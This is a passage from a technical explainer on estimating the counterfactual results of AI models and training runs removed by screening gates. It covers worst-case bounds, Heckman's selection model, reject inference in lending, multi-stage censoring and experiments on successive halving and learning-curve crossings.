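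An AI system that decides which training runs to stop, like the one in *LLMZero*, may offer the best opportunity to estimate how stopped runs would have done. A language model's answers can vary, so a developer can give it the same training record 100 times and count how often it stops the run. If it does so in 80 attempts, the run had about a 20% chance of continuing. A run that did continue with that chance can be counted as five similar runs, much as in a random follow-up sample with known chances of selection. This requires the exact version of the language model and all the input it received at the time. The method gives no information about runs that the model stops in all 100 attempts, and those may be most of the runs it stops.

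## Bounds and statistical models when no removed model is followed

Many developers have a single gate and have never followed a removed model. They can still work out how wrong an estimate could be and which assumptions would narrow the range of possible error.

In the 200-model example, the gate removed 80 models, and 30 of the 120 admitted models passed. Anywhere from none to all of the 80 could have passed, so without the gate, between 30 and 110 of the 200 candidates (15% to 55%) would have passed, and the washout share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

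The economist Charles Manski turned this calculation into a general method, known as worst-case bounds. For a pass rate, the bounds are

lowest = P(D = 1) × P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1)

highest = lowest + P(D = 0)

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives similar bounds for ratings by giving every missing case the lowest rating and then the highest. Every value in between also fits the data. The width of the range is the fraction of candidates removed, so more data of the same kind doesn't narrow it. According to the records Mansouri took from LendingClub, a US lender, the company issued 53,367 loans in 2012, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications. If it had accepted every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

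According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, but abandoned them because they were often very wide. The bounds also require an outcome with a limited range. Macro-F1 lies between 0 and 1, but training loss has no maximum, so a few missing runs could raise the average loss without limit.

A wide range can still be more useful than a precise answer to a different question. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises social scientists who insist on a single number and so produce credible estimates of quantities that matter little to the decision. When the decision is about a gate, the 25% pass rate of admitted models is one such quantity.

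### Assumptions that narrow the range

A natural assumption is that removed models are no more likely to pass than admitted ones. Under this assumption, at most 20 of the 80 removed models (25%) would have passed, so the washout share is at least 75%. The pass rate without the gate would then be between 15% and 25%.

That 25% comes from only 120 models, and its 95% interval is roughly 18% to 33%. The minimum washout share for the gate in general, not only for this batch, could therefore be as low as 67%.

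A developer with early scores can also assume that models with higher early scores pass at least as often as models with lower ones. Economists call a variable used this way a monotone instrumental variable, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits the idea to Manski and Pepper. In the earlier example with a cut-off at 50, 17% of models scoring 50–60 passed, and all 80 removed models scored 40–50. Under this assumption, at most 17% of the 80, or about 14 models, would have passed, which raises the minimum washout share to 83%.

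Both assumptions can fail when a gate removes models for reasons other than weakness. Suppose the gate removed 40 of the 80 because they were weak and 40 because they seemed dangerous, and the later stages test only usefulness. The models that seemed dangerous may be unusually capable. If half of them and 5% of the weak models would pass the later stages, that makes 22 of the 80, or 27.5%. The washout share is then 72.5%, below the supposed minimum of 75%. A five-minute training test creates a similar problem by giving low scores to large models that do well later. Comparing only models of similar size would help, if the gate lets some large ones through.

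Gates of different strictness also narrow the range, as in the example where a very lenient gate put the washout share between 66% and 91%. Comparing gates can sometimes also show that an assumption is false. Suppose two review teams each receive 200 models that were meant to be assigned at random, and each admits 180. If 20 of the first team's models pass, the pass rate for all candidates is between 10% and 20%. If 60 of the second team's models pass, it is between 30% and 40%. No single pass rate fits both ranges, and chance would rarely produce such a gap. Either the teams received different kinds of model, or they affected the later results through something besides their choice of which models to admit.

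### Varying how different the removed models are

A developer can try a series of assumptions instead of defending one. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) limit how far the outcomes of unselected cases may differ from those of selected cases with the same recorded features. One version requires the outcome rate among unselected cases to lie between two chosen multiples of the rate among selected ones. Setting both multiples to 1 assumes that hidden information makes no difference. Loosening them as far as possible gives Manski's worst-case bounds.

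A simplified version for the 200-model example, ignoring recorded features, multiplies the admitted models' 25% pass rate:

| Removed models' pass rate, as a multiple of the admitted models' | Removed models that would pass | Washout share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 12 | 85% |
| 1 | 20 | 75% |
| 2 | 40 | 50% |

A developer cannot tell from the records which row is right, but can calculate how high the multiple must be to justify abolishing the gate. Abolishing it would take 14,400 further trials. If one more finished model is worth 1,000 trials, the gate is worth keeping unless more than 14 of the 80 would have passed, which requires a multiple above about 0.72. The developer then has to judge only whether the multiple is likely to exceed 0.72. Rambachan and colleagues call such a threshold a breakdown value.

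They applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. A credit score built from the funded loans had a mean squared error 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes. The researchers then assumed that unfunded applicants could be more likely to default than similar funded ones, up to a chosen multiple. The gap between income groups remained until that multiple reached 1.69. Anyone claiming that the score is equally accurate for both groups would have to argue that hidden differences are at least that large.

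Individual decisions were more sensitive. Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious score that allowed for a multiple of up to 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score would change the decision on 10% of all applications.

The method requires overlap, so a developer whose gate has a fixed cut-off has to use a cruder comparison, like the one in the table.

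Rambachan and colleagues also derive bounds from a proxy, a substitute outcome recorded for everyone. A bank might use credit card defaults to learn about mortgage defaults. Suppose all 200 models take a shortened version of the later tests, and 4 of the 80 removed models pass it. Among admitted models, the short version gives the same result as the full version 90% of the time. If it is equally accurate for removed models, it is wrong about 8 of the 80, and between 4 and 12 of them would pass the full version. The number is 12 if all 8 errors are models that failed the short version, because those 8 would pass along with the 4 that passed the short version. It is 4 if the errors include all 4 models that passed the short version, because only the other 4 misjudged models would then pass.

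The washout share is therefore between 85% and 95%. Unlike the assumption that removed models are no better than admitted ones, this one also implies that the gate removes some good models. It fails if the short version is less accurate for removed models, for example because many of them are slow starters.

### Choosing between two gates

The missing results matter less when a developer only wants to know whether another gate would make fewer mistakes. Suppose a new gate would remove 25 of the 120 admitted models, of which 23 failed later and 2 passed, and would admit 10 of the 80 removed ones. Both gates treat the other models the same way, so only these 35 affect the comparison. The old gate made at least 23 mistakes on them. The new gate would make 2, plus one for each of the 10 newly admitted models that failed, so it would make at most 12. If wrongly admitting a model counts the same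 as wrongly removing one, the new gate is better however the removed models would have done.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* proves a general result based on the same idea. To test an existing rule, the method assumes that the rule's decision was correct wherever the outcome is missing, which is the hardest case for any competing rule. If the existing rule can still be improved on under this assumption, one alternative rule makes fewer errors for each of two groups of people whatever the missing outcomes are, without increasing the difference between the groups' selection rates.

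The theorem excludes kinds of case in which no outcome is known or all the known outcomes are the same. It therefore doesn't cover a gate with a fixed cut-off, although the simple count above still works there. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its authors are still developing a way to apply this result to limited samples.

### Heckman's selection model

Heckman's selection model, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, gives a single estimate instead of a range. *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026) describes it as the classical parametric correction, meaning that it assumes a particular mathematical form for the missing information. It has two equations, one for admission and one for the later score, S:

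D = 1 if a + bX + cZ + u > 0

S = m + kX + e

X is the early score, and Z is something that affects admission but not later results. The term u covers everything else that influenced the reviewers, and e covers everything else that influences the later score. The statistical model assumes that u and e are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, the reviewers noticed real strengths and weaknesses that nobody recorded.

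Let t = a + bX + cZ, and let σ be the standard deviation of e. With u scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the average later score of admitted models is

m + kX + ρσλ, where λ = φ(t)/Φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area to its left, which is also the chance of admission. The correction, λ, is large for models that were unlikely to get in, because a model admitted against the odds probably made a good impression. The analyst proceeds in four steps:

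1. Use all the candidates to estimate each one's chance of admission.
2. Calculate λ for each admitted model.
3. Fit the admitted models' later scores to X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.
4. Predict the removed models' scores from m, k and ρσ.

Suppose models with a certain early score have a 60% chance of admission, σ is 10 points and ρ is 0.5. Then λ is 0.64, and the admitted models average 3.2 points more than all models with that early score, while the removed models average 4.8 points less. An analyst who ignored selection would therefore overestimate the removed models' scores by 8 points.

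Everything depends on ρ. In an earlier example, reviewers admitted 60 of 100 models with the same early score, and 30 of the 60 passed. In a version of Heckman's model for pass-or-fail results, any of these values of ρ fits those numbers exactly:

| ρ | Of the 40 removed models, how many would pass | Washout share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32 | 19% |
| 0 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 81% |
| 0.67 | 4 | 90% |
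| 0.8 | 2 | 96% |

We can use the variable Z to tell which row is right. Suppose reviewers admit 60 of these 100 models when computing time is scarce, but would admit 90 when it is plentiful. If their hidden impressions don't predict which models pass (ρ = 0), the pass rate stays at 50% when they admit 90. If ρ is 0.67, most of the extra models fail, and the rate falls to about 38%. We can therefore estimate ρ from the change in the pass rate.

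This is the same kind of information that strict and lenient gates provide, and it also requires that Z have no other effect on later results. If a shortage of computing time also led to shorter later tests, the estimate would be wrong. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (2026) uses such a condition, called an exclusion restriction, with several others to recover the distribution of outcomes when the outcome affects whether it is recorded. According to the paper, this does not recover each missing outcome. Similarly, a developer might estimate the washout share accurately without learning which removed models to bring back.

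Software will fit Heckman's model even without Z, but the estimate then depends entirely on the assumed shapes of the two equations. The model assumes that the later score rises with X in a straight line, while λ follows a curve, so it attributes any bend in the admitted models' scores to selection. The expected bend from selection is tiny. As the chance of admission rises from 31% to 69%, λ falls from 1.14 to 0.51, and at the midpoint it is only 0.03 below a straight line. With ρσ at 5 points, that is about a seventh of a point on the later test, and detecting it would take tens of thousands of models. If the later test were harder to improve on near the top of its scale, that could easily produce a larger bend, which the analyst would mistake for evidence about the reviewers. Semiparametric versions of the model make weaker assumptions about these shapes, so they depend more on a good Z.

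With a fixed cut-off, the early score alone decides admission, so there is no influence from reviewers' impressions for λ to correct. The developer can only extend a straight line below the cut-off, as Thorndike's correction does.

Heckman's method also requires some record of every removed case. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) contrasts this with truncation, where the data contain no record of the cases that were not selected. DeepSeek-R1 70B is a truncated case because the brain-scan team dropped it before the first phase, so it has no early score to put into the admission equation.

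### How lenders infer the missing repayments

Lenders have used reject inference for decades, but its results depend heavily on assumptions. A lender might assume, for example, that refused applicants would have defaulted twice as often as accepted ones, and add them to its data at that rate. This is like using one row from the table of multiples without showing the others. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the usual assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

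*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a case from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Of the accepted borrowers, 169 defaulted. A team had earlier used a statistical correction to estimate how the other applicants would have behaved. The new paper, by a member of that team, reproduces the earlier analysis and concludes that the data do not identify what the correction was meant to adjust for. The reproduction also revealed two errors in preparing the data, neither of which changed the conclusions. One arose because the files for accepted and rejected applicants had different categories for the same variable.

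Mansouri notes that LendingClub's files also record the two groups differently. The recorded amount of an issued loan may be less than the applicant asked for, while a rejected application shows the full request. A model fitted to the issued loans would therefore wrongly treat the two amounts as the same measure. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they kept full scores for admitted models but only rounded ones for removed models.

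Some checks on rejected applicants appear to confirm the original decisions without testing them. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on lending to small businesses in Malaysia, built a scorecard from approved applicants and applied it to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk. The paper takes this as a sign that the rejections reflected real credit risk. The ratings suggest that the rejected applicants had features associated with default among approved ones, but nobody observed whether they would have repaid, so the check can't show how many rejections were mistakes.

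Reject inference can also do harm when a lender repeatedly retrains its model on inferred outcomes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites research by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that accuracy can rise in such a cycle while recall collapses. Recall is the share of the target cases that a model finds. In the 200-model example, a gate that predicted failure for every candidate would be right 81% of the time but find none of the 38 models that would pass.

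### Recording every missing result as a failure

The simplest way to complete the records is to assume that every removed model would have failed, which sets the washout share to 100% without evidence. Medical researchers often make a similar assumption when they record untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, list several studies that did this and show how it can make a group that doctors test less often seem healthier than it is.

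Suppose a developer has 100 large and 100 small models, and every model has a 20% chance of passing, whatever the gate decides. The gate removes 60 of the large models and 20 of the small ones. Of the models that remain, 8 large and 16 small ones will pass on average. If the developer records every removed model as a failure, large models seem to pass 8% of the time and small ones 16%. A new gate trained on these records would remove too many large models.

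Chang and Wiens instead fill in each missing test result with an estimated probability. Their method repeatedly updates these estimates, based partly on how likely each patient was to be tested. On simulated data and on a sepsis task using hospital data, it reduced bias between groows while ranking patients about as well as other methods. The method assumes that the recorded features contain everything that links testing to illness, and it can't learn about kinds of patient that nobody tests.

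In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) trust experts where they seem to agree, even though only one expert judged each case in the records. To estimate agreement, they train software to predict the experts' decisions, then check whether a confident prediction depends on many experts or only a few. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, which the recorded outcomes alone can't reveal.

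### A model of several stages at once

Most AI models go through more than one screening stage. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model of multi-stage screening and applies it to an emergency department, where doctors send patients home, to a hospital ward or to intensive care. The records show survival or death only for patients the hospital admitted.

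The model starts with each patient's average risk of death given the recorded features:

φ = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βX))

Here φ is a risk, not the height of the normal curve as in Heckman's model. The intercept, α, sets the risk for a patient with average features, and the coefficients, β, set the effect of each feature. A doctor may also notice something that nobody records, such as slurred speech, so the doctor's risk estimate, p, varies around φ. The parameter δ controls how much the doctor learns from this hidden information. Patients go home if p is below one threshold, to intensive care if it is above a higher one, and to a ward if it is in between. Patients who stay have more features recorded, and the doctor makes a new estimate at the next stage.

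The likelihood is the probability that the statistical model would produce the recorded data. A patient sent home contributes only the probability that p was below the first threshold. An admitted patient contributes the probability of each decision, multiplied by the probability of the recorded outcome. Software then estimates all the parameters together by combining the likelihood with prior distributions, which express what the researchers considered plausible in advance.

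Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets in which they knew every outcome. They compared it with different ways of fitting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. AUC again measures ranking, and calibration error measures the gap between predicted risks and actual rates.

| Method | Mean error in α | Mean error in β | AUC | Calibration error |
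|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel model | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.786 | 0.040 |
| Regression on observed outcomes only | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.722 | 0.302 |
| Regression with missing patients recorded as survivors | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.739 | 0.166 |

Recording missing patients as survivors is like assuming that removed models would have failed, because both give every unseen case the outcome the decision-maker expected. For α and β, recording them as survivors was worse than ignoring them. If the true risk for an average patient were 25%, a downward error of 1.74 would reduce the estimate to about 6%, while a downward error of 0.16 would reduce it to 22%. The error is likely to be downward when missing deaths count as survivals.

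Sadhuka and colleagues simulated the data using the funnel model's assumptions, and drew α, β and δ from the distributions that the model used as its priors. These results therefore show how well the model works when its assumptions are true. Real decisions might follow different rules, and the simulations don't show how large the errors would then be.

One of those assumptions, that the doctor's estimate, p, is the patient's true risk, matters especially for a gate. It would mean that reviewers correctly estimate each model's chance of passing and remove those with the lowest chances. Among models with the same recorded features, the removed ones would then always be worse on average than the admitted ones. If reviewers were put off by clumsy phrasing that had no effect on later results, the funnel model would treat their dislike as evidence about those results and overestimate the washout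 share.

The prior on δ can also have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose a developer applies the statistical model to the 100 AI models with the same early score. Reviewers admitted 60 of them, and 30 of those passed. If δ is 0.34, the middle value of Sadhuka and colleagues' prior, about 15 of the 40 removed models would have passed. If δ is 1.3, only 4 would have passed. Both values fit the record exactly, but under the prior, the chance that δ is 1.3 or more is less than 1%. Data on AI models with varied features would help to estimate δ, but only by relying on the assumed shape of the risk formula.

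The hospital study can't show whether the assumptions hold in practice. It covered 425,087 visits to a Boston emergency department, and about half of the patients went home, so the records don't show whether they died. The model was well calibrated when the researchers checked its predictions against intensive-care admissions and deaths among hospitalised patients, but neither check covers the patients who went home. The model also estimated that women needed a slightly higher risk of death than men to enter intensive care, 5.1% compared with 4.5%. Sadhuka and colleagues say they can't explain the difference, which might have causes other than bias, such as women arriving more often when the unit was full.

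A developer can check such a statistical model by following some of the removed AI models, a kind of check that was not possible in the hospital study. In the example with 40 removed models, about 7 of 20 chosen at random should pass if δ is 0.34, and about 2 if δ is 1.3.

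## Experiments that trained every candidate to the end

Some researchers have avoided the problem of missing results by training every candidate to the end and saving its scores along the way. They can then apply a gate to the saved scores and look up the final results of the candidates it would have removed. This gives the same information as a shadow gate. The candidates are mostly small models that take little compute to train, so the results apply less directly to large models.

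### Successive halving and curves that cross

Several of these studies test successive halving, a standard way to divide training time among candidates. Suppose a developer has 16 candidates and full training takes 16 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train all 16 candidates for one epoch and drop the worse half.
2. Train the other 8 until they reach two epochs and drop the worse half.
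3. Train the remaining 4 until they reach four epochs and drop two.
4. Train the last 2 until they reach eight epochs and drop one.
5. Train the winner to 16 epochs.

This takes 48 epochs, compared with 256 for training every candidate fully. The candidate that would have ranked first after full training has to survive four cuts, the first after a sixteenth of that training.

Successive halving works well if the candidates stay in roughly the same order throughout training. A learning curve plots a model's performance against training time or the amount of training data, and the order changes wherever two curves cross. For example, two curves cross if candidate A's error after n epochs is 20% + 30%/n and candidate B's is 10% + 50%/√n.

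| Epoch | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| 16 | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 20.3% | 15.0% |

B has the higher error until about epoch 18, so a developer who compared the two at epoch 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 would drop B. By epoch 100, B has the lower error by about 5 points. Researchers use the term "short-horizon bias" for the tendency to discard models that start slowly.

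Developers use learning-curve extrapolation to try to predict such crossings. They choose a formula, such as error = a + b/nᶜ, and fit it to a candidate's scores so far. If the fit implies that the candidate's final error will very likely be worse than the best result so far, they stop training it.

Three exact readings are enough to fit this formula. B's error falls by 14.6 points between epochs 1 and 2, and by 10.4 points between epochs 2 and 4. The ratio of the two drops equals 2ᶜ, so c is 0.5, and the readings then give a = 10% and b = 50%. The fitted formula correctly predicts an error of 15% at epoch 100, so the developer keeps B.

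A small measurement error can make the prediction badly wrong. If the reading at epoch 4 were 36% instead of 35%, the same calculation would predict an error of 21.5% at epoch 100, and the developer would drop B and keep A. More readings reduce the effect of noise, but a real curve may not follow the chosen formula. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, note that such formulas often do no better than choosing the candidate that is ahead at the last measurement.

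### Stopping after one epoch

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) compared successive halving and extrapolation with a much cruder rule, which is to train every network for one epoch and then keep the best three. The 17 prediction tasks included recognising handwritten digits and judging credit risk. All the networks were small and fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

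For each of 13 classification tasks, the team sampled 1,000 random configurations of 17 settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, and trained each one for 100 epochs. Complete learning curves for the other four tasks came from an existing collection. The team then simulated searches on these records. Each search drew 200 configurations, applied a stopping rule, trained the best three to completion and returned the best of those. They repeated every search ten times and used the same draws for every rule.

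Training all 200 configurations fully takes 20,000 epochs. The one-epoch rule takes 200 epochs plus 300 for the three finalists, a total of 500, or 2.5% as many. It usually found a network about as good as the one that full training found, but on at least four tasks its network was worse by a statistically significant margin.

The more sophisticated methods improved little, if at all, on a rule that trained every network for the same number of epochs. By varying that number from 1 to 100, Egele and colleagues obtained a wider range of good compromises between training time and quality than with any other method on 16 of the 17 tasks. One extrapolation method used about a tenth of the full training time whether the confidence required to stop a network was set at 50% or 95%. Egele and colleagues suspect that the method underestimated the uncertainty of its predictions. Another method, which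 used a neural network to extrapolate the curves, saved almost no training.

The one-epoch rule probably did well partly because many of the candidates were very poor. On one task about a third of the networks did worse than a constant guess, and on three others about 80% did. This is unsurprising when the learning rate can be anything from 0.00001 to 10. Engineers who start with sensible settings have fewer obvious failures to remove, so they need early tests that can distinguish between candidates of similar quality.

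The team also left out of the records about 150 of every 1,000 configurations because they failed, for example when the numbers in the calculation became too large. An early test would presumably have caught many of these, so leaving them out may understate how well the one-epoch rule works.

A rule that finds the best network can still remove other usable ones, which lowers its washout share. Suppose that the best 20 of the 200 networks would meet a developer's pass mark. A rule that keeps three must remove at least 17 of them, so its washout share can't exceed 180 out of 197, or 91%, even if it always keeps the best network. Those removals don't matter to a developer who needs only one network, but they do matter to one who wants to know how many usable candidates the gate removes.

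The use of a time limit may explain why these results seem to conflict with Chavarro Polania's study, in which a five-minute test would have removed the eventual winner. A fixed time favours small models, whereas after one epoch every network has seen the same data. Egele and colleagues acknowledge that some configurations train much faster than others, and that developers may need to limit training by time instead of epochs.

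Counting epochs can also be unfair because some networks make many more updates per epoch than others. In the study, a network could update its weights after every example or after every 512 examples, a 512-fold difference. The rule also has no obvious equivalent for language models, many of which see most of their training text only once, so one epoch is nearly the whole run. Egele and colleagues suggest using the loss from within the first epoch to stop even earlier, but leave that for future work.

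### Learning curves that get worse before they get better

Yan and colleagues measured how often learning curves have awkward shapes. Their database covers 28 learning methods, from decision trees to small neural networks, on 265 tabular datasets. The curves plot error against the number of training examples instead of training time. They start at 16 examples, and each later point uses about 9% more than the last. To separate real changes from noise, the team repeated every measurement 25 times with different splits of the data.

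A curve counted as well-behaved if more data never made the model worse and the improvement gradually slowed. On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, 14.3% of curves significantly broke at least one of these conditions. The test could produce false alarms for up to 5% of curves, so chance doesn't explain the whole figure. An earlier version of the database, with fewer points on each curve, had suggested about 8%.

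Different shapes cause different mistakes at a gate:

- **Peaking.** The error falls, rises for a while and then falls again. A test near the peak makes the model look worse than it will be. This happened in 4.4% of curves.
- **Dipping.** The error falls, then rises and doesn't recover. An early test makes the model look better than it will be, so it may take a place from another model. This happened in 7.1% of curves.
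- **Phase transition.** The error falls suddenly after a long period of slow progress. A test before the drop gives little sign of it. Yan and colleagues found examples by eye but did not count them.

Some of this behaviour is predictable. The error of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method for separating groups, tends to peak when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of features in the data. If the data has 64 features, a developer should avoid judging the method after training it on 64 examples. For small neural networks, many of the peaks arose because the software divided the data into batches and sometimes left only one or a few examples in the last batch. Rescaling the features removed those peaks. A developer who dropped a network because of such a peak would be rejecting it for a flaw in the training set-up.

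Whether a gate is wrong to remove a model depends on whether the order of the models changes between the early test and the end, so the 14.3% is not the fraction of removals that would be mistakes. Candidates A and B both have well-behaved curves, but the curves still cross. A model with a badly shaped curve may also stay behind the others throughout.

To study crossing directly, Yan and colleagues chose five methods whose curves rarely cross and five whose curves often do, and ran successive halving on each group. In the first group, it almost always picked the best or second-best method. In the second group, it picked neither in about 80% of cases when it started with 16 training examples.

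Picking one of five methods at random would miss the top two only 60% of the time. In the second group, relying on the earliest scores was therefore worse than picking at random, because the methods that were ahead at the start tended to finish behind. The researchers chose this group for its frequent crossings, so 80% is close to a worst case.

Yan and colleagues also tried starting successive halving later, with 59 examples at the first cut instead of 16. The method then did much better in the group with frequent crossings, and the gap between the groups narrowed. A developer who suspects that early cuts are removing slow starters can therefore try delaying the first cut before turning to a more complicated method.

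### Choosing training data with small models

Developers of language models often use small models to choose which text to train a large one on. Here the gate removes a collection of text, and the counterfactual outcome is how well a large model trained on that collection would have done. Magnusson and colleagues point out that researchers had validated such choices only "without observing the counterfactual outcome". For example, researchers might train one large model on the chosen text and find that it did well, but that wouldn't show whether another collection would have been better.

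The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (weights), on each of 25 collections. It used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. At the largest size, the team ran all three seeds to completion. At smaller sizes, it stopped the second and third runs early to save computing time. The project took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. The team tested each model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and used the average score at 1 billion parameters to decide which collections were actually better.

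Ranking the collections with models of 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order. Training one of these models takes a little over 2% of the computing needed at 1 billion parameters, because a smaller model needs fewer calculations per token and was trained on proportionally fewer tokens. Each tenfold increase in computing raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by roughly the same amount. For the same amount of computing, a larger model stopped partway was about as informative as a smaller one trained to the end.

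The main alternative is a scaling law, a formula that describes how performance improves with size. It serves the same purpose as learning-curve extrapolation, with computing in place of training time. Magnusson and colleagues used two formulas in sequence for each collection:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

In the first formula, C is the computing used in training and L is the loss. As C increases, L falls towards E but never below it. The second formula is an S-shaped curve that converts loss into benchmark accuracy. The analyst fits all the other parameters to results from at least three small sizes, then calculates the accuracy that each collection should give at the full size.

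A scaling law can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another, which a ranking at a single size cannot do. But none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried made better decisions than the simple ranking with the same amount of compute. The reason may be the same as for candidates A and B, where a one-point error was enough to spoil a good prediction. Magnusson and colleagues say that the trends they observed cross frequently, though it is hard to tell real crossings from noise. They also take the success of the simple ranking as a sign that crossings between the small sizes and the full size are fairly uncommon. These two claims can both be true if many of the crossings are between collections of nearly equal quality.

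The 1-billion-parameter results that the team treated as correct are also noisy. For some collections, scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If two collections truly differ by 1 point and their runs vary that much, comparing averages of three runs picks the wrong one about 27% of the time. The small models may therefore have been right about some of the 20% of pairs they seemed to get wrong.

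How well small models predicted the results depended heavily on the benchmark. They needed very little computing to predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but much more for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictors of the final ranking that did much better than chance were partly trained copies of the largest models.

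It often helped to score small models by the probability they gave the right answer, rather than by their accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a wrong one 50%. Better training text might raise the right answer's probability to 20%, but the model would still choose the wrong answer, so its accuracy wouldn't change. With this measure, Magnusson and colleagues could order about 80% of pairs correctly on two programming benchmarks where small models' accuracy had been almost uninformative. The measure didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks, and at sizes closer to the target, accuracy was usually the better guide.

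### What 80% of pairs means for the best candidate

A test that orders 80% of pairs correctly doesn't necessarily keep the best candidate 80% of the time. Twenty-five collections make 300 pairs, and the best collection appears in only 24 of them. A ranking could score 92% with the best collection last, if it got every other pair right, or 80% with the best collection first, if all 60 mistakes were in pairs drawn from the other 24 collections.

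How often a gate removes the best candidate depends mostly on how many candidates it keeps. Suppose the scores are roughly normal, so that ranking 80% of pairs in the same order corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between the small and large models' scores. A developer who starts with 25 candidates and drops the lower half will drop the eventual best only about 1% of the time. If the developer keeps only the top scorer, that rises to about 60%.

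The same early test can therefore be very safe or quite unreliable, depending on where the cutoff is set. Even a safe cutoff removes many candidates that would have finished in the upper half, but rarely the one that would have finished first.

Removing the best candidate may not matter much if the next one is almost as good. Many of the 25 collections were variants of one another, such as the same web pages with stricter filtering, so several may have been close to the best. Researchers often measure the loss as regret, how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best one.

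Some methods limit regret without promising to keep the best candidate. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) describes one for choosing among harnesses, the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions. Each stage removes the lowest-scoring harnesses but always keeps the original version. The proof covers the case where a cut removes the best new harness. Every new harness that survives that cut must have scored at least as well, so its true average can be lower than the best one's by at most their two measurement errors combined. If every score is within 3 points of the truth, one cut can lose at most 6 points.

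This reasoning applies only if every stage measures the same quantity. It limits the errors caused by too few trials, but it doesn't cover learning curves that cross, because a half-trained model's score can be perfectly accurate and still predict its final score poorly.

### A screen that usually removed the best configuration

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives an extreme example of an early test that measures the wrong thing. The experiment compared 19 configurations of standard learning methods on 15 datasets with some wrong training labels, using three patterns of wrong labels and five random seeds, for a total of 225 cases. Nikolaou had every configuration's results on correctly labelled test data, and so could see what each screen removed.

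The first screen kept only configurations that got at least 99% of their training examples right. It removed the best configuration in 85% of cases. When some labels are wrong, a configuration can match nearly all of them only by learning the mistakes. Good configurations usually don't learn the mistakes, so the screen often removed them along with those that had learned too little.

A looser screen, which kept the configurations whose training error was below the median, still removed the best one in 66% of cases. Removing half of them at random would have removed it in only about half the cases. A much more lenient screen estimated what fraction of the labels were wrong and removed only configurations whose training error was more than 2 points above that fraction. It never removed the best configuration, but it kept 17.6 of the 19 on average.

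This lenient screen was still better than chance. Removing 1.4 of the 19 configurations at random would have removed the best one in about 17 of the 225 cases.

In the second stage, Nikolaou trained two copies of each remaining configuration on separate halves of the data, then chose the configuration whose predictions differed least between the copies. The last column of the table shows the regret, which is the chosen configuration's extra error compared with the best of the 19.

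| First stage | Cases in which it removed the best | Average regret after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | none | 7.5 points |
| At least 99% of training examples right | 85% | 4.6 points |
| Training error below the median | 66% | 3.4 points |
| Allowance for wrong labels | none | 4.5 points |

The screen that removed the best configuration in two thirds of cases led to a better final choice than the screen that never removed it. The second stage was poor at identifying the best configuration and tended to choose very simple ones, whose copies agree with each other even when both are wrong. The stricter screens helped by removing many of these simple configurations.

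The second stage would therefore have rejected many of the best configurations even without the screen. With a better second stage, which also compared each configuration's predictions with the consensus of all 19, the average regret was about 2.1 points with the lenient screen and 2.2 with no screen. Nikolaou recommends improving the method for choosing among all the candidates instead of screening them by how well they fit the training data.

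### Stopping a test once the result is certain

Sometimes a developer can stop a test early without changing whether the model passes. Suppose a model needs 60 right answers out of 100 and has only 8 after 50 questions. Even if it gets the other 50 right, it will finish with only 58, so the developer can remove it. Every model removed this way would have failed the full test, so the washout share for that test is 100%.

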